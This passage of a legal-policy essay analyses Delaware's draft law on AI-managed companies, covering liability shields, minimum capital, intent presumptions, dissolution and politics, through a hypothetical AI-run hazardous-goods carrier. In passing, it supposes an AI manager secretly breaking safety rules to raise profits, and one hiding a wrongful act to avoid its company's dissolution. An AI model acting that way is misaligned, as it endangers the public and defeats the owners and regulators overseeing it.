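Section 81-303 would give an AIC's member ordinary limited liability. It would also protect the member from a claim that matters especially for AI, that the AIC and its software were simply the member's tools under agency law. That claim would fail if the AIC was adequately capitalized when it caused the harm.

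If the AIC was short of capital, the member would lose this extra protection but would not automatically owe the damages. The victim would still have to persuade a court that the AIC had acted as the member's instrument or agent. Even so, rich members would have a strong reason to keep the AIC funded. If its cash fell even slightly below the minimum, a member with $20 million could face a claim for the full $10 million.

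Even when the AIC has enough capital, a member can also be liable if they used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "wilful" broadly, to include violations that the offender should have known were illegal. But the member must have "used" the AIC for the violation, so a member who asks only for higher profits, and never learns that the AI manager is breaking safety rules to achieve them, would probably keep the protection.

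Like the owners of any company, members also remain liable for their own carelessness, such as telling the carrier's AI manager to ignore weather warnings.

*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from the lawyer's podcast and newsletter The Innovation Attorney, treats logging the agent's activity and notifying business partners as further conditions of the shield. Section 81-303 contains neither condition. But the piece also points out that the log could be used as evidence to defeat the shield. Because members may read all of the AIC's records, a victim could use the log to argue that a member should have known the AIC had strayed outside its purpose.

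### The hazardous-goods accident under the draft

Suppose the carrier is an AIC that leases its trucks, has no debts and holds only the minimum capital. One of its trucks causes $10 million in damage, and the carrier is strictly liable. The victims sue the AIC, whose public certificate of formation names its member and the agent who accepts lawsuits for it. They might also sue the AI manager's developer if they could prove a defect or carelessness.

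If the member's shield holds, the result depends almost entirely on the minimum.

| Minimum capital | Victims collect from the AIC | Victims' remaining loss | Yearly saving from the $30,000 precaution | Does the carrier buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $9.9 million | $1,000 | No |
| $1 million | $1 million | $9 million | $10,000 | No |
| $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $6.5 million | $35,000 | Yes |
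| $10 million | $10 million | None | $100,000 | Yes |

The Secretary of State could therefore make the carrier careful by setting a minimum of just over $3 million, but victims would still bear most of the loss from an accident.

The member's duty to add capital could change these figures substantially. After the accident, a carrier with $1 million owes $10 million. To be adequately capitalized again, it would need assets of more than $11 million, so the member would have to add more than $10 million. If creditors could enforce this duty, they would collect in full from any member who could afford it, and limited liability would give members very little protection.

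A member would reply that Section 81-303 rules out liability for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Victims would answer that the duty to add capital is separate from liability for those debts, that the capital test expressly counts contingent liabilities, and that the draft lets creditors enforce the duty.

The member's argument seems stronger. Protecting members whose AIC had enough capital at the time of the harm would have little purpose if those members had to cover all the damages afterwards. A court might instead let victims recover only the shortfall at the time of the accident. If the carrier had let its cash fall from $1 million to $200,000, the member would owe $800,000. But the text allows either reading. The legislature could add a sentence to clarify which one applies, and for a $10 million accident the choice could make a $9 million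 difference to the victims.

A smaller problem comes from another clause, which requires an AIC to reimburse its member for liabilities that come with being a member, except those that result from breaching the member's duties of loyalty and care or the limits on payouts. The duty to add capital is not among the exceptions. Read literally, the clause would let a member whom creditors forced to put in $800,000 ask the AIC to pay it back, which would defeat the purpose of that duty.

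Victims outside Delaware might have a better chance of compensation. The draft applies Delaware law to the member's liability, and to the AIC's own torts unless the usual choice-of-law rules point to another state's law. The Innovation Attorney reports that scholars have begun to ask whether another state's courts would respect the shield when one of their own residents was hurt. Courts normally respect the limited liability of companies from other states, but the AIC would be a new kind of company, and judges might be less willing to do so for it.

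### A member with no money

A victim with a right to make the member pay can recover no more than the member owns. In general, the member could be a person or a Delaware company, but only organizations could apply for the trial. An individual who wanted to take part would therefore have to make a company the AIC's member. That company's limited liability would protect them, so a victim might have to pierce the veil of a second company to reach their savings.

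Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized and that the AIC will be too. The definition of adequate capitalization was written for AICs, so the committee would have to decide how it applies to an AIC's parent company. If the committee required each company to hold $1 million, and a court fully enforced the duty to add capital, victims of the $10 million fire could collect $2 million. The precaution would then save the two companies $20,000 a year in expected damages, still less than its $30,000 cost.

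The member might not have its $1 million by the time of the accident, because the draft requires it to show that it has the money when it applies but not to keep it. After approval, it could pay the money to its own owner, subject to the ordinary rules against transfers that cheat creditors. If the member went bankrupt, it would stop being the member, and the AIC would dissolve unless somebody took its place. The member would still owe the missing capital but probably couldn't pay it.

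The committee can attach conditions to an approval, so it could close this gap by requiring a guarantee from whoever owns the member, as banks often do when they lend to small companies. A fixed rule in the statute would be safer, because the committee has to decide most applications within 30 days.

The draft is more effective against an owner who divides one carrier into ten. It bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, which prevents chains. One company could still be the member of ten AICs, but each would need the minimum capital. At $3.5 million each, the ten carriers would have to hold $35 million in total, so the division would no longer save money.

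An AIC could avoid this cost by owning ordinary companies, since the draft bars it only from owning other AICs. The AI manager could put each truck in an LLC with no minimum capital, and accident victims would then have a claim against that LLC. The committee might notice such a plan in an application. The rule would be more effective if it covered every company an AIC controls.

### Presumed knowledge and intent

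Section 81-103 presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee. A company sued for fraud therefore could not win merely by pointing out that software has no state of mind. This is close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend, and it complements California's AB 316, which stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense.

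The draft also presumes that the AIC knows anything its AI agent has stored or can derive from its abilities and training. For a large language model, that covers a great deal, so the carrier would have trouble claiming not to know that certain containers leak in hot weather if published research shows that they do.

The presumption of intent fits fraud better than accidents. A fire is a foreseeable result of carrying flammable goods in weak containers, so the carrier's AI manager might be presumed to have intended it. The presumption could expose the AIC to punitive damages. It could also reduce what victims recover, because liability insurance usually excludes harm the insured intended, and an insurer might cite the presumption to avoid paying. The AIC could probably try to rebut the presumption, but the draft doesn't explain how. Limiting the presumption to laws that require intent would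 avoid the problem.

The presumption concerns the AI agent, not the member, so it could help a victim win against the AIC but would not by itself show that the member used the AIC for a wilful violation.

### Dissolution as a penalty

The Delaware House of Representatives draft would let a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that lacked capital, broke the law or acted outside its purpose. During the trial, the Secretary of State could also order immediate dissolution on reasonable grounds to believe that the member had committed a violation or was about to. The member could appeal to the committee, but no further.

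When an AIC is dissolved, it pays its debts and returns anything left to the member. The member loses only future profit, and there is little of that in a short trial. An established carrier with $1 million in assets might value its future profits at $3 million, which would be enough to make the precaution worth buying. An AIC that earned $300,000 a year could expect at most $600,000 over a 24-month test. With $1.6 million in assets and profits at stake, the precaution would save it only $16,000 a year. The threat of dissolution would weaken further towards the end of the test, unless the member hoped that Delaware would make AICs permanent and wanted a clean record.

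Dissolution may affect the AI manager more than the member. A task-bound agent that ignores money might still avoid an act that would end its deliveries. But it would have the same reason to hide the act, and nobody has tested how AI managers respond to the threat of dissolution over a long period.

The trial also makes it harder to start again under another name. A new AIC would need the committee's approval, and applicants must disclose past sanctions against themselves and their key personnel. The disclosure does not cover the AI agent, so a newly formed applicant with a different contact person could propose the same model, with the same memory and instructions, and have no sanctions to report. Asking for the agent's history as well would be an easy improvement.

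Some victims would discover their injuries too late to sue. A dissolved AIC can publish a notice in a Delaware newspaper, and most remaining claims then expire after three years. If the carrier's containers had been leaking a chemical that causes cancer after fifteen years, the claims would expire before the victims got sick. A court can order a dissolved AIC to set money aside for future claims, but only if the AIC applies for the order, and not for claims likely to expire under the three-year rule.

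### The politics of the shield

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organization, that the liability shield is the incentive to take part in the supervised trial. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, argues that AI agents already do business and that nobody is clearly accountable when they go wrong. He cited the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms. If one of those agents made a bad trade, however, the bank would be an obvious defendant. The argument is more persuasive for agents whose users are anonymous or abroad, but those users are the least likely to apply.

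Supporters also expect other states to follow. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, they compare the Delaware proposal to the state's earlier inventions, such as the public benefit corporation, which people doubted at first and later copied.

Delaware would collect $1,000 a year in tax from each AIC. Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to that revenue and that she wanted to write AICs into permanent law if the trial went well. The committee's power to refuse applicants is one of the draft's best safeguards, and a permanent law might not keep it. LoPucki's argument about competition for registrations suggests that Delaware would then also be under pressure to keep the minimum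 capital low.

The draft leaves the most dangerous uses to the committee's judgement. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded that it could but said he did not believe a company would do that.

Critics focus on the shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, a post for corporate lawyers, asks why anyone would create a company to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Jenkins also mentions that Ann Lipton, another commentator, doubts the form would protect owners as intended. One reason to share that doubt is that the duty to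 add capital is unclear.

An owner can already form an ordinary Delaware LLC and let an AI agent make its decisions. Whether the shield is generous depends on how it differs from that option, and the two can be compared on the five assumptions behind deterrence.

| Assumption | Delaware AIC | Ordinary Delaware LLC run by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The victim can identify a defendant | The public certificate names the company and its member | The public certificate need not name the owner |
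| The defendant can pay | Minimum capital, which the member must restore | No general minimum |
| The assets stay within reach | No payouts that would leave the AIC below the capital test | No payouts that would leave it insolvent |
| The penalty comes often enough and is large enough | Signed records and state access to them may make detection likelier, but the draft sets no new fines | No special duty to record an AI's decisions |
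| The decision-maker responds to the penalty | Not secured, although the state can close the company | Not secured |

A well-funded AIC would be better for victims than a thinly funded LLC on the first three points. Baker's criticism applies best to the member's protection against claims that the AI was the member's tool, a protection that an LLC's owner does not clearly have. Legislators could drop it and keep the capital rules, but fewer companies would then volunteer for the trial.

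The dispute reached Congress on 26 October 2026, when James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reports that Comer was concerned the plan could shield owners and investors from liability for harm, and that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

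In the press release, carried by Targeted News Service, Comer also complained of a "lack of transparency". That complaint has some basis in the draft, which, as Quinn explains, would exempt records that participants submit to the state from Delaware's freedom of information law. People living near the carrier's depot could not use that law to obtain its proof of capital or incident reports, although victims could still seek the company's own records in a lawsuit.

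On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### Argentina and bans on AI personhood

Argentina proposed non-human corporations in 2026. A corporation that people can sue would satisfy the first assumption, because victims would have a defendant. The corporate form alone would not satisfy any of the others, which would depend on how much capital the corporation had to hold, when it could pay out profits, whether anyone had to cover a shortfall, and what penalties its manager faced.

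Argentina's choices could also affect accidents elsewhere. A court in another country would usually apply Argentine law to decide whether the owners of a company registered in Argentina had to pay its debts. A careless owner would have a reason to register in Argentina if it required much less capital than Delaware.

Some American states have instead banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognizing it. These laws prevent an AI from being sued in its own right, so victims must still sue the people and companies behind it. They do not make any of the five assumptions hold, because they do not require anyone to hold capital, keep records or carry insurance.

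A personhood ban probably would not stop an AIC from doing business in those states either, because the AIC's legal person is the company and the AI agent only manages it. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, targeted AI-run firms more directly, since it would have barred AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A company could get around such a rule by paying a human figurehead, unless the law required that person to do some managing.
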